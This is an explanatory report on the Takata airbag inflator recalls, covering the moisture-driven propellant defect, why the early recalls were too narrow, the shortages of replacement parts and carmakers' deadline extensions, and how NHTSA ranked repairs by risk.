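# The Takata airbag recall and the limits set by replacement supply

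## The defective inflators and the recalls that followed

The Takata airbag recalls are the largest series of vehicle recalls in U.S. history. Takata, a Japanese maker of seat belts and airbags, supplied carmakers around the world with inflators, the metal canisters whose propellant burns to fill an airbag with gas. Many of them contain a propellant that breaks down after years of exposure to moisture and changing temperatures. In a crash, such an inflator can rupture and throw pieces of steel at the people in the front seats. Nineteen carmakers have recalled about 67 million Takata inflators in the United States, according to *Takata Recall Spotlight* by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls. Manufacturers could not replace so many at once, so dangerous cars stayed in use for years. Ruptures have killed at least 28 people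 in the United States and injured more than 400, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026).

### How an inflator works

In Takata's frontal inflators, an igniter sets off a small booster charge, which lights a larger charge of propellant that produces most of the gas. Takata pressed this main propellant from powder into wafers and tablets. A sound wafer burns layer by layer from the outside in, while the gas passes through a metal filter and out of vent holes into the bag. The whole burn takes less than a tenth of a second.

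The designer has to match the rate at which the propellant makes gas to the rate at which the vents let it out. The vents stay the same size throughout, so any sudden growth in the burning surface drives up the pressure, and higher pressure makes the propellant burn faster still. Engineers describe the second effect with St. Robert's law,

*r* = *aPⁿ*

where *r* is the burning rate, *P* the pressure, and *a* and *n* are constants of the propellant. Ten carmakers hired the rocket-motor manufacturer Orbital ATK to find out why the inflators burst. In fresh Takata propellant, Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016) puts *n* at about 0.5 near the top of the normal pressure range, so that a doubling of pressure speeds up the burning by some 40 percent. Low-density propellant behaved at high pressure as if *n* were larger. By Orbital ATK's calculation a value of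 0.8, at which the same doubling adds about 74 percent, is enough to burst the canister.

NHTSA hired the propellant chemist Harold Blomquist to review the investigations. The *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D.* (2016) puts the typical peak pressure in a healthy inflator at around 40 megapascals, roughly 400 times atmospheric pressure. With damaged propellant, the pressure typically jumps to between 80 and 100 megapascals and the steel housing ruptures. In one laboratory burn, the jump came 20 milliseconds after ignition and implied that the burning surface had suddenly grown 4.75-fold.

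### Why Takata chose ammonium nitrate

Until the late 1990s, the usual inflator propellant was based on sodium azide. TK Holdings (2016), Takata's American subsidiary, described this propellant's disadvantages in a history of the defect that NHTSA required. Sodium azide is highly toxic, and only about 40 percent of the propellant turns into gas, so a driver's airbag needs around 80 grams. The propellant Takata began producing in June 2000 converts 92 percent of its mass to gas. Takata could therefore make the smaller, lighter inflators that carmakers wanted, and its workers no longer had to handle sodium azide.

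The propellant's main ingredient was ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer. Its crystals change form and volume as they warm and cool, including at about 32°C. Repeated changes in volume can crack a pressed wafer, so Takata's chemists added potassium nitrate to suppress the change, producing phase-stabilized ammonium nitrate (PSAN). The stabilizer worked, and when Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Chemical Technology later examined propellant from cars that had been on the road for years, it found the crystal phase intact. Takata's engineers also knew that moisture could alter how the propellant burned, but concluded that they could manage this too.

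Former employees gave cost as another reason for the choice. The Anchorage Daily News' *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag* (2016), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes Takata as in trouble at the time, buying inflators from competitors after an explosion and flying them to its customers. Mark Lillie, then a Takata engineer, warned against ammonium nitrate in the late 1990s without effect. Takata's airbag modules reportedly cost 30 percent less than rival ones. Autoblog (2016), summarizing the same investigation, reported that General Motors asked its main supplier, Autoliv, to match the price. Autoliv tested a Takata inflator, which blew apart, and warned General Motors.

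Autoliv stood to lose a contract, and a new inflator bursting on a test bench is a different failure from one bursting after ten years in Florida. But some of Takata's own inflators also burst in validation tests in 2000. TK Holdings acknowledged that the final reports to carmakers left out such failures or altered the results. The company maintains that it fixed the fault behind those failures by changing how it processed a raw material, and that the fault did not cause the later ruptures on the road.

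### From moist air to a burst canister

Three outside laboratories did most of the work on the cause: Fraunhofer for Takata, the engineering consultancy Exponent for Honda, and Orbital ATK for the ten carmakers. By spring 2016 they could draw on results from test firings of more than 220,000 inflators, and Takata and its laboratories had taken apart another 27,000. The laboratories agreed on the mechanism Blomquist describes. Their agreement is more persuasive because Takata and the carmakers had claims to settle with each other and would not naturally have favored the same explanation.

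Over the years, humid air leaks into the inflator past O-rings, igniters and foil tape. The booster charge absorbs most of the water at first, which protects the main propellant. In a hot parked car, however, the booster releases some of that water, and the main propellant absorbs it. The main propellant leaves the factory with at most 0.05 to 0.12 percent water by weight, depending on the year of production. Somewhere above 0.1 to 0.2 percent, daily temperature swings begin to alter its structure. Small crystals of ammonium nitrate merge into larger ones, a process similar to Ostwald ripening, and leave gaps that join into channels. The propellant wafer swells a little and loses density, though its chemical composition hardly changes.

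The damage has no effect until the airbag fires, when hot gas enters the channels and ignites the wafer internally as well as at its surface. Orbital ATK filmed this with X-rays. In a normal firing, the wafers shrank but kept their shape. In a rupture, the wafers had swollen against one another before ignition, and the flame spread inside them partway through the burn.

Steady heat alone does not harm the propellant, and can even help, because it dries the propellant out. The hot-and-cold cycles in the standard durability tests also dry it, because the cold air that the inflator draws in at the bottom of each cycle holds almost no water. An inflator could therefore pass every test its customers set and still fail in a hot, humid city such as Miami.

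Orbital ATK concluded that a rupture requires three conditions: PSAN propellant without a drying agent, an inflator assembly that lets moisture in, and long exposure to repeated heating in the presence of moisture. Its engineers concentrated on ageing and did not try to determine how much poor workmanship adds to the risk. However, they found that Takata had crimped a measurable share of passenger inflators beyond the permitted diameter, which loosens the seal. Location made a large difference even within Florida. Among passenger inflators recovered from a single car model, 45 of 544 (8.3 percent) from Miami-Dade County failed in testing, compared with 3 of 192 (1.6 percent) from Duval County, in the north of the state.

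Exponent built a computer model to estimate how long the damage takes. The model adds up the moisture that moves in and out of the air space around the main charge, as a percentage of the propellant's weight, and assumes that a rupture becomes possible after the total passes 8 percent. For the inflator type with the worst record, the total reaches 8 percent after 8.3 years in Miami, 9.0 in Houston, 12.6 in Washington and 19.1 in Denver. Inflators of that type first ruptured in the hot and humid region in year nine, so the model fits the case that Exponent checked it against. The model is sensitive to its inputs, and the Miami figure falls to 6.4 years with the wetter propellant that Takata's earlier specification allowed. Blomquist accepted the method but wanted more research on whether it captures the differences between car models.

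In May 2016 NHTSA adopted the common finding that most of the ruptures came from time, temperature cycling and moisture. Takata (2016) described the cause in much the same terms that July. NHTSA divided the country into three zones by how long an inflator takes to become dangerous. This was six to nine years in the hottest and most humid states and ten to fifteen in the middle band. For the coolest states, Blomquist gave fifteen to twenty-five years, and NHTSA gave fifteen to twenty in its fact sheet. Every zone had an upper limit, so all of Takata's frontal PSAN inflators without a drying agent would become dangerous if they stayed in cars long enough. Nobody could tell by inspecting an installed inflator whether it was already dangerous.

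### How a recall works

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify the owners and repair the defect free of charge. The report describes the defect and lists the affected products, and that list determines the size of the recall. NHTSA can investigate, press a reluctant company to act and order a recall.

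NHTSA may also order a manufacturer to speed up the repairs if it finds that they will probably not be finished within a reasonable time, that delay carries a risk of serious injury or death, and that the company can reasonably go faster by finding more sources of parts or more repair shops. NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016) contains such findings for the Takata repairs. Because of the last condition, NHTSA can speed up a recall only as far as manufacturers and repair shops can make and fit the parts.

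### Why the early recalls were too small

For several years, Takata and its customers limited each recall to inflators they believed a factory mistake had affected. In 2007 they learned of three driver's inflators that had ruptured, in Arizona, South Carolina and Puerto Rico. Takata had made all three within about two weeks in the autumn of 2000. According to TK Holdings, its engineers found that two unusual practices from that period had left propellant in damp air, and they concluded that moisture during manufacture had caused the ruptures.

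They ruled out moisture that entered later because inflators recovered from cars passed a helium leak test. They reasoned that helium atoms are smaller than water molecules, so a canister that held helium should also keep out water. This was probably the most damaging error of the investigation. A helium test checks for leaks and would not be expected to reveal water diffusing through nylon igniters and rubber O-rings over years of warming and cooling. Takata also told Honda that without a recall, three to five more ruptures might occur in the next eight years. That estimate assumed a constant failure rate, but the failure rate of an ageing defect changes over time.

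Honda's first recall, in November 2008, covered about 3,940 cars. NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2015) attributes the recall to a fault in a propellant press at Takata's plant in Moses Lake, Washington, but TK Holdings dates the press theory to June 2009, after that recall. TK Holdings' date is more likely to be right because Honda told NHTSA in September 2009 that it had changed its view of the cause since 2008.

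After inflators outside the first recall ruptured in Oklahoma and Florida, Takata now blamed an old manually controlled press, the Stokes, for producing low-density wafers. Honda recalled about 440,000 cars in mid-2009, and in early 2010 it added the remaining inflators that Takata's records linked to the Stokes. NHTSA had meanwhile opened an inquiry into whether Honda had acted in time, but closed it in May 2010, partly on the ground that everything from the suspect press was already under recall. The Senate Commerce Committee later faulted the agency for not opening an investigation into the defect itself until June 2014.

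In August 2011 another driver's inflator ruptured in Florida. Takata's records listed its propellant as coming from a newer press, but after reviewing them Takata concluded that they were wrong and that propellant from the Stokes press had got into one chamber. Honda then recalled every inflator made while the Stokes press was in use. Takata's explanation was plausible because only that chamber had burst, and it allowed the company to keep attributing the ruptures to the Stokes press despite a case that seemed to contradict that theory.

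Passenger inflators had begun to rupture too. In April 2013 Takata reported a defect in some of them and offered two more manufacturing explanations: workers had switched off a device that rejected badly pressed wafers, or had left propellant on the assembly line over weekends. One of Takata's engineers thought the evidence was against both. Almost none of the low-density wafers he had examined were underweight, so the device would not have rejected them, and production records contradicted the weekend explanation. He expected the recall to include sound inflators and miss dangerous ones, and he declined to present the explanations to customers. The recall still went ahead based on them. A month later BakerRisk, a consultancy working for Takata, calculated that a significant amount of water could seep into a correctly built passenger inflator over about eight years in a hot, humid climate.

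On August 6, 2013, a driver's inflator that Takata had made in January 2005 ruptured in Florida. Takata had retired the Stokes press more than three years before making it, and none of the factory theories could explain the rupture.

The theories had some basis. Blomquist distinguishes an early group of inflators with manufacturing faults from a much larger group that Takata built as intended but that failed with age. The early failures made the problem in the larger group harder to see. In that larger group, the shortest time from manufacture to rupture was about seven and a half years. Production began in mid-2000, so ruptures from ageing could hardly have occurred before the end of 2007. For some years after that, only inflators from the first batches were old enough to burst, so a weakness in the whole design looked like a problem with those batches. Each recall covered the inflators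 that resembled those already known to have burst, and the rest stayed in cars and continued to age.

Treating the defect as regional was a similar mistake. By May 2014, six ruptures from the new group were known, all in Florida and Puerto Rico. In June, at NHTSA's urging, carmakers agreed to replace certain inflators in those two places, Hawaii and the US Virgin Islands. This was a sound place to start, but after a driver's inflator failed outside the region, NHTSA demanded nationwide action in November 2014. Takata refused, saying the data did not support it, and gave way only in May 2015, when it filed four defect reports and the recalls of driver's inflators became national.

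Even large test programs could miss a dangerous defect. Takata had fired 1,900 driver's inflators of one type from hot and humid areas without a rupture, so that type stayed out of the recall. On December 22, 2015, one of them ruptured in a 2006 Ford Ranger in South Carolina and killed the driver. Carmakers began recalling that type in January 2016. If one inflator in a thousand were ready to burst, 1,900 tests would produce no ruptures about 15 percent of the time, and there would still be a thousand dangerous inflators in every million cars.

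### The size of the recall and the number of victims

When NHTSA issued the Coordinated Remedy Order in November 2015, setting the sequence and deadlines for repairs, the recall covered about 23 million inflators in about 19 million vehicles from twelve manufacturers. The counts differ because many cars have a defective inflator on both sides. In May 2016 the recall covered 28.8 million inflators in at least 24 million cars, as Cars.com reported in *Feds Push Takata to Recall 35 to 40 Million More Faulty Airbag Inflators* (2016).

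That month NHTSA acted on the finding about the root cause and stopped waiting for each type of inflator to show ruptures. Takata agreed to a schedule for recalling all its remaining frontal PSAN inflators that lacked a drying agent by the end of 2019. NHTSA's *Vehicles Affected*, an archived page on the recall, put the addition at 35 to 40 million inflators. By December 2016, about 61 million inflators were under recall or scheduled for it, and nineteen vehicle manufacturers were affected. The total has since grown to about 67 million inflators.

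NHTSA counts 67 million airbags in "tens of millions of vehicles", but news reports often give the figure as 67 million vehicles, as Reuters did in the Claims Journal article. That article also gives a worldwide total of more than 100 million vehicles, which is probably a count of inflators rather than vehicles.

By December 1, 2016, NHTSA had confirmed 220 ruptures in the United States. Eleven drivers had died and at least 184 people had reported injuries, including cuts to the face and neck, broken facial bones and loss of sight. The death count was 18 in January 2021 and at least 28 by November 2026, with at least 20 of the deaths in Hondas. Seventeen of the 28 deaths were added to the count after NHTSA had established the cause and scheduled the full recall, ten of them after January 2021. By that month, according to NHTSA, carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million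 of the 67 million inflators. All 28 deaths involved inflators without a drying agent, although Honda and Toyota have now begun to recall some inflators that contain one.

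## Why replacement inflators could not be made fast enough

A shortage of parts, not of repair capacity, held the recall back. In late 2014 American Honda told NHTSA that its dealers had enough service capacity to meet demand for recall repairs. Takata could not make enough replacement inflators alone, and another company's inflator is not a direct substitute in a car designed around Takata's.

### What a replacement needs

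An inflator sits in a tight space in the steering wheel or dashboard, so its size and shape must match a particular airbag module in a particular car. Its gas output must also match, because a bag that fills too slowly is not full when the occupant reaches it, and one that fills too fast can itself cause injury. A rival's inflator may burn a different propellant, so engineers must show that it fills the same bag acceptably. NHTSA noted in the Coordinated Remedy Order that some rival inflators performed closely enough to Takata's that manufacturers could modify them and install them safely in Takata's modules.

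Carmakers normally need several years to design, develop and validate an airbag module for a new car, according to a Ford letter attached to NHTSA's *Fifth Amendment to the November 3, 2015 Coordinated Remedy Order* (2017). To save time, Ford looked for existing inflators that needed few changes, from suppliers that had capacity or could add it quickly. Even so, its schedule for the Ranger pickup's passenger inflator ran about 17 months, from April 5, 2016 to September 12, 2017. The schedule gives the length as 375 days, which must mean working days.

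More than a third of that time, 133 working days, went on ordering modules for the tests. Impact tests and vehicle crash tests followed. Another series, with 24 modules, covered "out of position" occupants, meaning people too close to the airbag when it fires. Ford also planned tests on a sled, which reproduces the deceleration of a crash without destroying a car. Another 54 deployments were to check the design, some of them with inflators that engineers had aged by heat. Production tooling took another 77 working days. Finally, 18 deployments had to confirm that inflators from the production line worked as well as the test parts. The replacements also had to meet the cars' original design standard, which covered an average-sized man and a small woman, each with and without a seat belt.

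A bigger factory would do little to shorten the engineering work on replacement inflators. Ford, which was validating inflators for eight vehicle lines at once, told NHTSA that this work was "heavily front-loaded" and that a review of its process had found no further time to save. However, Ford did not have to repeat the work for every car, because it could use an approved part in vehicles that joined the recall later.

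Carmakers then needed production capacity to make the part. Ford bought a new production line for its passenger inflators and estimated that a second would take about twelve months to build. A carmaker without its own line needed a contract with a supplier that had spare capacity. NHTSA found that by late 2016, companies that had joined the recall late were looking for that capacity in an already crowded market.

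### Takata's output and the alternative suppliers

Takata raised its capacity from about 85,000 replacement kits a week at the end of October 2014 to 91,000 by the start of December and 122,000 by late January 2015, according to the figures it gave NHTSA. In March it announced that it would double production to about 900,000 kits a month by September, according to Automotive Fleet's *Takata Boosting Replacement Air Bag Production* (2015). Takata normally made replacement inflators only in Mexico. To meet the target, it added production in the United States, Germany and China, the industry data service MarkLines reported.

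A kit contains an inflator and the other parts a dealer needs to install it, such as a wiring harness. Takata built kits around other companies' inflators as well as its own, so it could increase its output of kits much faster than its output of inflators. A supply-chain diagram in NHTSA's slides, *Summary of Priority Groups*, shows three alternative suppliers, Autoliv, Daicel and ZF TRW, sending inflators to Takata. Takata then sent finished kits to the carmakers' parts centers, which passed them through regional warehouses to dealers. A carmaker could therefore buy an inflator from one of Takata's rivals and still depend on Takata to deliver it.

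In May 2015 Takata produced about 730,000 replacement inflators and 1,167,000 kits. If each kit held one inflator, other companies supplied about 437,000 inflators, or 37 percent. Takata expected to make about 850,000 inflators a month by October. The other companies were due to provide more than 1.9 million that month, about 70 percent of the 2.8 million kits that Takata produced for the whole world. Their inflators accounted for about 90 percent of the growth in kit production since May.

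In December 2014, Honda became the first carmaker to turn to a supplier other than Takata for its replacement parts (Autoblog, 2014). Carmakers had thought this impractical because changing suppliers could take a year or more (motors.mega.mu, 2014). Honda's new supplier, Takata's Swedish rival Autoliv, planned to add capacity in its existing factories and begin deliveries in about six months (Autoliv, 2014).

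Autoliv had estimated that capacity for another 15 million inflators a year would cost $30 million to $50 million (Gardner Business Media, *Autoliv Will Make Millions of Replacement Airbag Inflators*). It then agreed with several more carmakers to add capacity for up to 25 million inflators in 2015 and 2016 (AutoInformed, *Autoliv Confirms it is Taking Business Away from Takata*). Autoliv set aside roughly $50 million to expand its Utah inflator plant for these orders (Gardner Business Media, *Autoliv to Supply 25 Million Replacements Airbag Inflators*).

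Daicel, a Japanese chemical company, needed longer because it was building a new factory. In February 2015 it announced a second American inflator plant, in Mesa, Arizona. It brought the project forward by about a year and expected to start production around March 2016, according to *Daicel to Build Replacement Parts Amid Takata Recalls* (2015). This 13-month schedule was faster than that of Daicel's first American inflator business, in Kentucky, which began operations 19 months after it was established, according to the company history in The Auto Channel (2015).

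For faster results, Daicel turned to its factory in Hyogo, Japan, where it planned to hire about 100 workers and raise output around the middle of 2015. It had about 20 percent of the inflator market but had not yet decided how much capacity to add, according to Just Auto's *Daicel to boost air bag inflator output to meet demand*. The decision depended on how many replacements carmakers would need, which nobody knew in early 2015.

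The cost of capacity was probably not the main obstacle. Based on Autoliv's estimate, enough extra capacity to make 61 million inflators in a single year would have cost about $120 million to $200 million, or only two or three dollars per inflator. The figure is rough because it assumes that existing factories had room to expand and may leave out the engineering for each car.

### How long the replacements would take to make

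A simple formula shows how the size of the recall and the rate of production worked against each other:

*T* = *N* / (*c* × *s*)

The time in months needed to make the replacements is *T* = *N*/(*sc*), where *N* is the number of inflators to replace, *c* the number of replacements made each month, and *s* the share that goes to the American market. NHTSA did this calculation for Takata alone in November 2015. With *N* at 23 million, *c* at 850,000 and every inflator going to the United States (*s* = 1), production would take at least 27 months.

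The table below extends the calculation to earlier production rates and to the December 2016 total of 61 million inflators. Each kit counts as one inflator and *s* stays at 1, so every figure is a best case for American owners.

| Production rate | Replacements a month | Months for 23 million | Months for 61 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takata, October 2014 | about 370,000 | 62 | 166 |
| Takata, January 2015 | about 530,000 | 44 | 115 |
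| Takata's own inflators, October 2015 | about 850,000 | 27 | 72 |
| All kits, October 2015 | about 2,800,000 | 8 | 22 |

In the year to October 2015, Takata more than doubled its output, which cut the time needed to make 23 million inflators from 62 months to 27. Over the next thirteen months, the number of inflators to be replaced grew by a factor of about 2.7. Takata alone would then have needed 72 months, longer than the 62 months the smaller recall would have taken at the October 2014 production rate. Only the alternative suppliers brought the time down to a tolerable length, and in December 2016 NHTSA concluded that no single company could make all the replacements in a reasonable time.

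The last row is too optimistic because other countries needed parts too. By mid-2016 carmakers had recalled roughly 100 million Takata inflators worldwide, according to Gardner Business Media's *Autoliv Profits Rise 9%*. If each country had received parts in proportion to its need, the American share, *s*, would have been about 0.6, and 61 million replacements would have taken about 36 months at the October 2015 rate. NHTSA also worried about *s* and required carmakers to report how many parts they were buying for the United States and how many for recalls elsewhere. Mercedes-Benz warned the agency that a similarly broad recall in another country would disrupt its whole timetable.

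The formula overstates the wait in one respect. The recalls behind the 61 million were to continue until the end of 2019, so carmakers did not need all the parts at once. However, the 61 million did not include new inflators of the old defective design that dealers had fitted as temporary repairs, and these would need replacing later. The official count also changed so much that a supplier could have built far too many or too few production lines. In June 2015, NHTSA's *Notice of Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (2015) put the number needing replacement at about 34 million. Five months later the agency's figure was 23 million, and a year after that it was 61 million.

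A more serious weakness is that the formula treats inflators as interchangeable. Producing 2.8 million kits a month does not help the owner of a Ford Mustang if none of them fits a Mustang. Each type of inflator has its own *N*, *c* and *s*, and *c* is zero until engineers have validated a replacement. In February 2017, Ford expected to have no replacement passenger inflators by the end of March for about 400,000 Mustangs in the hottest and most humid region.

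### The carmakers that missed their deadlines

NHTSA set deadlines for each carmaker to have enough parts to begin repairs on a given group of cars. From December 2016, a carmaker that expected to miss a deadline had to request an extension, normally at least 45 days ahead. A responsible officer had to explain under oath why the parts would be late, how the company was developing and obtaining them, and how many it would have by the deadline.

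BMW received the first extension in March 2016. NHTSA's *Second Amendment to November 3, 2015 Coordinated Remedy Order* granted extensions to three more carmakers that September, and its *Fourth Amendment to November 3, 2015 Coordinated Remedy Order* granted one to Nissan in December. The largest extensions came in November 2017. The table lists all extensions granted from September 2016 on.

| Carmaker | Date granted | Vehicles | Extension | Main reason |
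|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | September 2016 | not stated | 3 months | Trouble validating a new inflator |
| Daimler Vans | September 2016 | about 7,800 | 2 weeks | Takata's production schedule and shipping time |
| Ford (2013–2014 Mustang) | September 2016 | not stated | 1 month | Manufacturing problem outside the inflator |
| Nissan | December 2016 | 619 | about 1 month | Gap in supply during a change of inflator |
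| Ford | November 2017 | about 2.4 million, plus some Ranger pickups | 1 to 9 months | Development and validation; a wiring part for the Ranger |
| Mercedes-Benz | November 2017 | about 1.2 million | mostly 6 to 12 months | Development, then limited production |
| BMW | November 2017 | about 476,000 | 1 to 6 months | Production and validation problems |
| Mazda | November 2017 | about 5,000 | 4 to 7 months | Dependence on Ford's replacement |

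Ford's delay came partly from wanting permanent replacements that contained no ammonium nitrate. Other carmakers accepted desiccated inflators, which still use phase-stabilized ammonium nitrate (PSAN) but add a drying agent to keep moisture from it. Ford acknowledged that these might be available sooner. Its caution looks more reasonable now that Honda and Toyota have begun recalling some desiccated inflators, but it left Ford owners driving longer with the old inflators.

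Some automakers that chose desiccated inflators also faced delays. General Motors needed three more months because it had trouble validating one. Nissan ran short of replacements while switching to desiccated inflators and offered rental cars to affected owners of the 2006 Infiniti M.

A minor component delayed the Ford Ranger's permanent repair. Ford had not developed a replacement without ammonium nitrate before the fatal rupture of December 2015, because the truck's driver's inflator had passed Takata's 1,900 test firings. By June 2017 Ford had a source for the new inflator and production was under way, but the wiring harness Takata had specified included a connector from a supplier Ford had not approved. Takata had to release a new connector and find an approved source for it, and then Ford had to test the harness. Meanwhile, Ford had 5,722 temporary replacements available. About 361,000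 Rangers were affected, and some 70,000 of them had already received a temporary replacement.

Mazda's B-Series pickup was a version of the Ranger that Ford had designed and built, so Mazda had to wait for Ford to finish the replacement inflator. That inflator came from Autoliv, a new supplier for this part, and Mazda told NHTSA that development had started over as a result.

Only one production line could make replacement driver's inflators for Mercedes-Benz, whether temporary or final, and the passenger line was busy with other modules. Making temporary parts would have taken capacity from the final ones and delayed the parts engineers needed for testing, which could have prolonged development. Mercedes-Benz calculated that temporary parts would arrive only four to six weeks before the final ones. To save time, its supplier agreed to start production at its own risk as soon as the design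 and the module's performance were approved.

BMW depended more on Takata itself. On March 17, 2017, it learned that a manufacturing problem at Takata would delay the start of production of passenger inflators for the X5 and X6 by 12 weeks. BMW considered another supplier but concluded that switching would take even longer. In August it reported a further delay for the same models, caused by a validation problem and a lack of staff.

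Daimler Vans normally began a recall when it had 30 percent of the parts, but Takata's first batches did not become available until September 2016. Air freight from Germany then took only 12 to 14 days, and distribution to dealers took a few more days.

NHTSA suspended some of the 2017 deadlines while it considered carmakers' requests for more time. It granted the extensions in November, more than seven months after the earliest of those deadlines. Refusing the extensions would have produced few additional parts, because a carmaker whose replacement was still in testing could not comply with an earlier date. The agency did require carmakers to make their best efforts and to warn owners.

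### Spare capacity and late orders

In December 2016, NHTSA found that some alternative suppliers still had limited capacity for future orders, and that suppliers and carmakers could add more with time and investment. At least one carmaker, which NHTSA did not name, had taken significant steps to secure enough parts, including additional supply lines. Others had struggled to find a supplier in time or to settle on an acceptable part. These findings complicate the account in the extension letters, which make the shortage look like a matter of engineering and crowded factories.

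Autoliv's forecasts fit this finding. Its 2015 agreements provided for capacity of up to 25 million inflators over two years, or 12.5 million a year. In January 2016 Autoliv expected to deliver up to 20 million, mainly from 2015 to 2017, or less than 7 million a year. By mid-2016 its forecast was 30 million over four years, still only 7.5 million a year. The company had also said it was prepared to expand further as the recall grew, Just Auto reported. In 2017, while Ford and Mercedes-Benz were asking for more time, Autoliv's sales of replacement inflators in North America fell, according to MarkLines' *Autoliv, Inc. Business Report FY ended Dec. 2017*.

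These figures suggest that by about 2016 total manufacturing capacity was no longer the tightest limit. Many carmakers were waiting for an approved design, and when they got one depended on when they had started work on it. The figures do not show that millions of usable inflators were available, because "up to" 25 million was a maximum and a production line with spare capacity cannot make a part that engineers are still testing.

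Ford began work on the Ranger's passenger inflator in April 2016. If it had started on November 3, 2015, when NHTSA issued the Coordinated Remedy Order, the same 17 months would have ended in April 2017, more than two months before the first deadline for those trucks. Ford was also still considering a second production line in February 2017. If it had ordered one a year earlier, the line could have been ready by then, although it would have had nothing to make until testing was complete.

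Ford replied to this criticism that NHTSA's decision in May 2016 to recall all the remaining inflators came "unexpectedly" and took away more than two years that carmakers had counted on for developing parts. In November 2015 the inflators in question were not yet under recall, and the timetable then in force allowed until the end of 2018 to decide whether the remaining ones had to be replaced. Ford's account of the formal schedule is fair, but it is less convincing about what a cautious company could have foreseen. By late 2015 the recall had expanded several times, and NHTSA had warned carmakers that further Takata inflators might need replacing.

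Honda, which had more urgent reasons than most carmakers to find parts, went to Autoliv eleven months before the Coordinated Remedy Order. It does not appear among the companies that received extensions up to November 2017. Its early start may explain this, but the choice of inflator also affected how soon parts were ready. Some delays had nothing to do with supply. NHTSA found that certain carmakers had enough parts to begin repairs but had not shown this in the agency's online lookup tool.

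Late ordering made the shortage worse. Much of the delay occurred because carmakers ordered replacements only for the inflators under recall at the time, and the recall kept growing.

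## How scarce parts were shared out by risk

Because replacements were scarce, NHTSA and the carmakers tried to send them first to the cars whose airbags were most likely to hurt someone. They ranked cars mainly by the inflator's age and position and by the climate where owners had kept the car.

*Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding*, Ridella's October 2015 presentation for NHTSA, explained the ranking. A nine-year-old car that has always been in Miami is more likely to have a rupture than a three-year-old car there or a nine-year-old car in Ohio. The inflator's position doesn't affect whether it ruptures, but it affects whether anyone gets hurt, because a moving car always has a driver and may have no passenger. Everyone killed by a rupture up to then had been driving. According to NHTSA, about one in ten drivers whose inflator ruptured had died. Cars with defective inflators on both sides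 ranked highest.

### Why the order of repairs matters

Suppose a recall covers five million cars. In one million of them, 2 percent of airbag deployments end in a rupture, and in the other four million, 0.1 percent do. Dealers receive 250,000 parts a month and fit them all, so the work takes 20 months whichever cars they repair first. These numbers are hypothetical.

The expected number of ruptures during the 20 months is

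*R* = *d* × (*N*₁*p*₁*w*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂*w*₂)

where *d* is the chance that a car's airbag deploys in a given month, *N* the number of cars in each class, *p* the chance that a deployment ends in a rupture, and *w* the average number of months a car waits for its part. NHTSA has estimated that about half of one percent of vehicles have an airbag deployment each year, which makes *d* about 0.04 percent.

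| Order of repair | Average wait, riskier cars | Average wait, other cars | Expected ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier cars first | 2 months | 12 months | 37 |
| Random | 10 months | 10 months | 100 |
| Riskier cars last | 18 months | 8 months | 163 |

In this example, repairing the riskier cars first leaves 63 percent fewer expected ruptures than repairing cars at random. Doubling the supply of parts but still handing them out at random would reduce expected ruptures less, by 50 percent.

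The calculation assumes that all the cars have the same chance of an airbag deployment, that the risk of rupture stays constant, and that owners come in when called. The last assumption matters most. If 30 percent of the riskier cars never came in and dealers moved on to the next cars in line, the expected ruptures over the same 20 months would be about 76 if the riskier cars were called first and 120 if cars were called at random. The advantage of calling the riskier cars first would shrink from 63 to 37 percent. The assumption of constant risk is also unrealistic, because the defect worsens with age. Cars at the back of the queue become more dangerous as they wait, so the ranking needs regular revision.

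### The dispute over regional recalls

In 2014 NHTSA and the carmakers rationed parts more crudely by leaving most of the country out of the recall. By that November, the regional recalls covered 4.1 million cars in hot and humid areas (Claims Journal, *Federal Auto Safety Agency Wants Nationwide Recall of Takata Airbags*, 2014). The recalls were meant to send the limited supply of parts to places with a demonstrated risk and to collect used inflators for testing.

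The dispute began in August 2014, when the driver's airbag inflator in a 2007 Ford Mustang ruptured in North Carolina, outside the recall region, and injured the driver. NHTSA linked the case to five earlier ruptures of driver's inflators, all in cars that the regional recalls already covered. On November 18, NHTSA demanded that carmakers recall certain driver's inflators nationwide (*USDOT Calls for National Recall of Defective Takata Driver Side Air Bags*, 2014).

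Takata replied that recalling cars everywhere might divert parts from the places that needed them most and so lead to deaths, Claims Journal reported. The company estimated that such a recall would add 8 million vehicles, according to The Washington Times (2014). Takata planned to make 450,000 kits a month from January, so those vehicles alone would have needed about 18 months of production at one kit each. Hiroshi Shimizu, Takata's head of quality, conceded to senators that even this rate might be too slow, according to Fortune's *Takata warns about ability to fix deadly air bag flaw* (2014).

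Takata had also fired 1,057 inflators from outside the humid areas without a rupture. Of around 4,000 airbags it had tested, about 60 ruptured, all of them passenger airbags from Florida and Puerto Rico, according to IndustryWeek's *Takata Rejects Broader Airbag Recall*. This was fair evidence that the danger from passenger inflators was concentrated there, but the dispute was about driver's inflators. None of those had ruptured in Takata's tests, even among the ones from Florida, although several had ruptured on the road. Because the tests had not reproduced the known ruptures in the humid areas, they could not rule out others elsewhere.

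Takata had financial reasons to resist too. It had already set aside more than $750 million for recalls, and a credit analyst warned that a national recall would require more. Takata also argued that NHTSA could demand recalls from carmakers and makers of replacement parts but not from a part's original supplier, which NHTSA disputed.

NHTSA and Takata were close, however, on the principle of rationing. As late as November 9, NHTSA had said that the recalls should stay focused on the humid regions, and Shimizu (2014) quoted this position to the Senate with approval in *Testimony of Hiroshi Shimizu*. At the same hearing, Friedman (2014), the agency's deputy administrator, made nearly the same argument as Takata in *Statement of David J. Friedman*, saying that a national recall of all Takata airbags would take parts away from areas that clearly needed them. NHTSA wanted a national recall for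 driver's inflators only, because it knew of no passenger inflator that had ruptured outside the humid areas, in tests or on the road.

Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal wanted the passenger side included. Markey cited the death of a passenger in Arizona, which is not a humid state. But the death occurred in 2003 in a Subaru of the 2004 model year, so the inflator had had no time to age. If a rupture did kill the passenger, a manufacturing fault was the more likely cause, and the death would then be little evidence of how far the climate-related danger extended.

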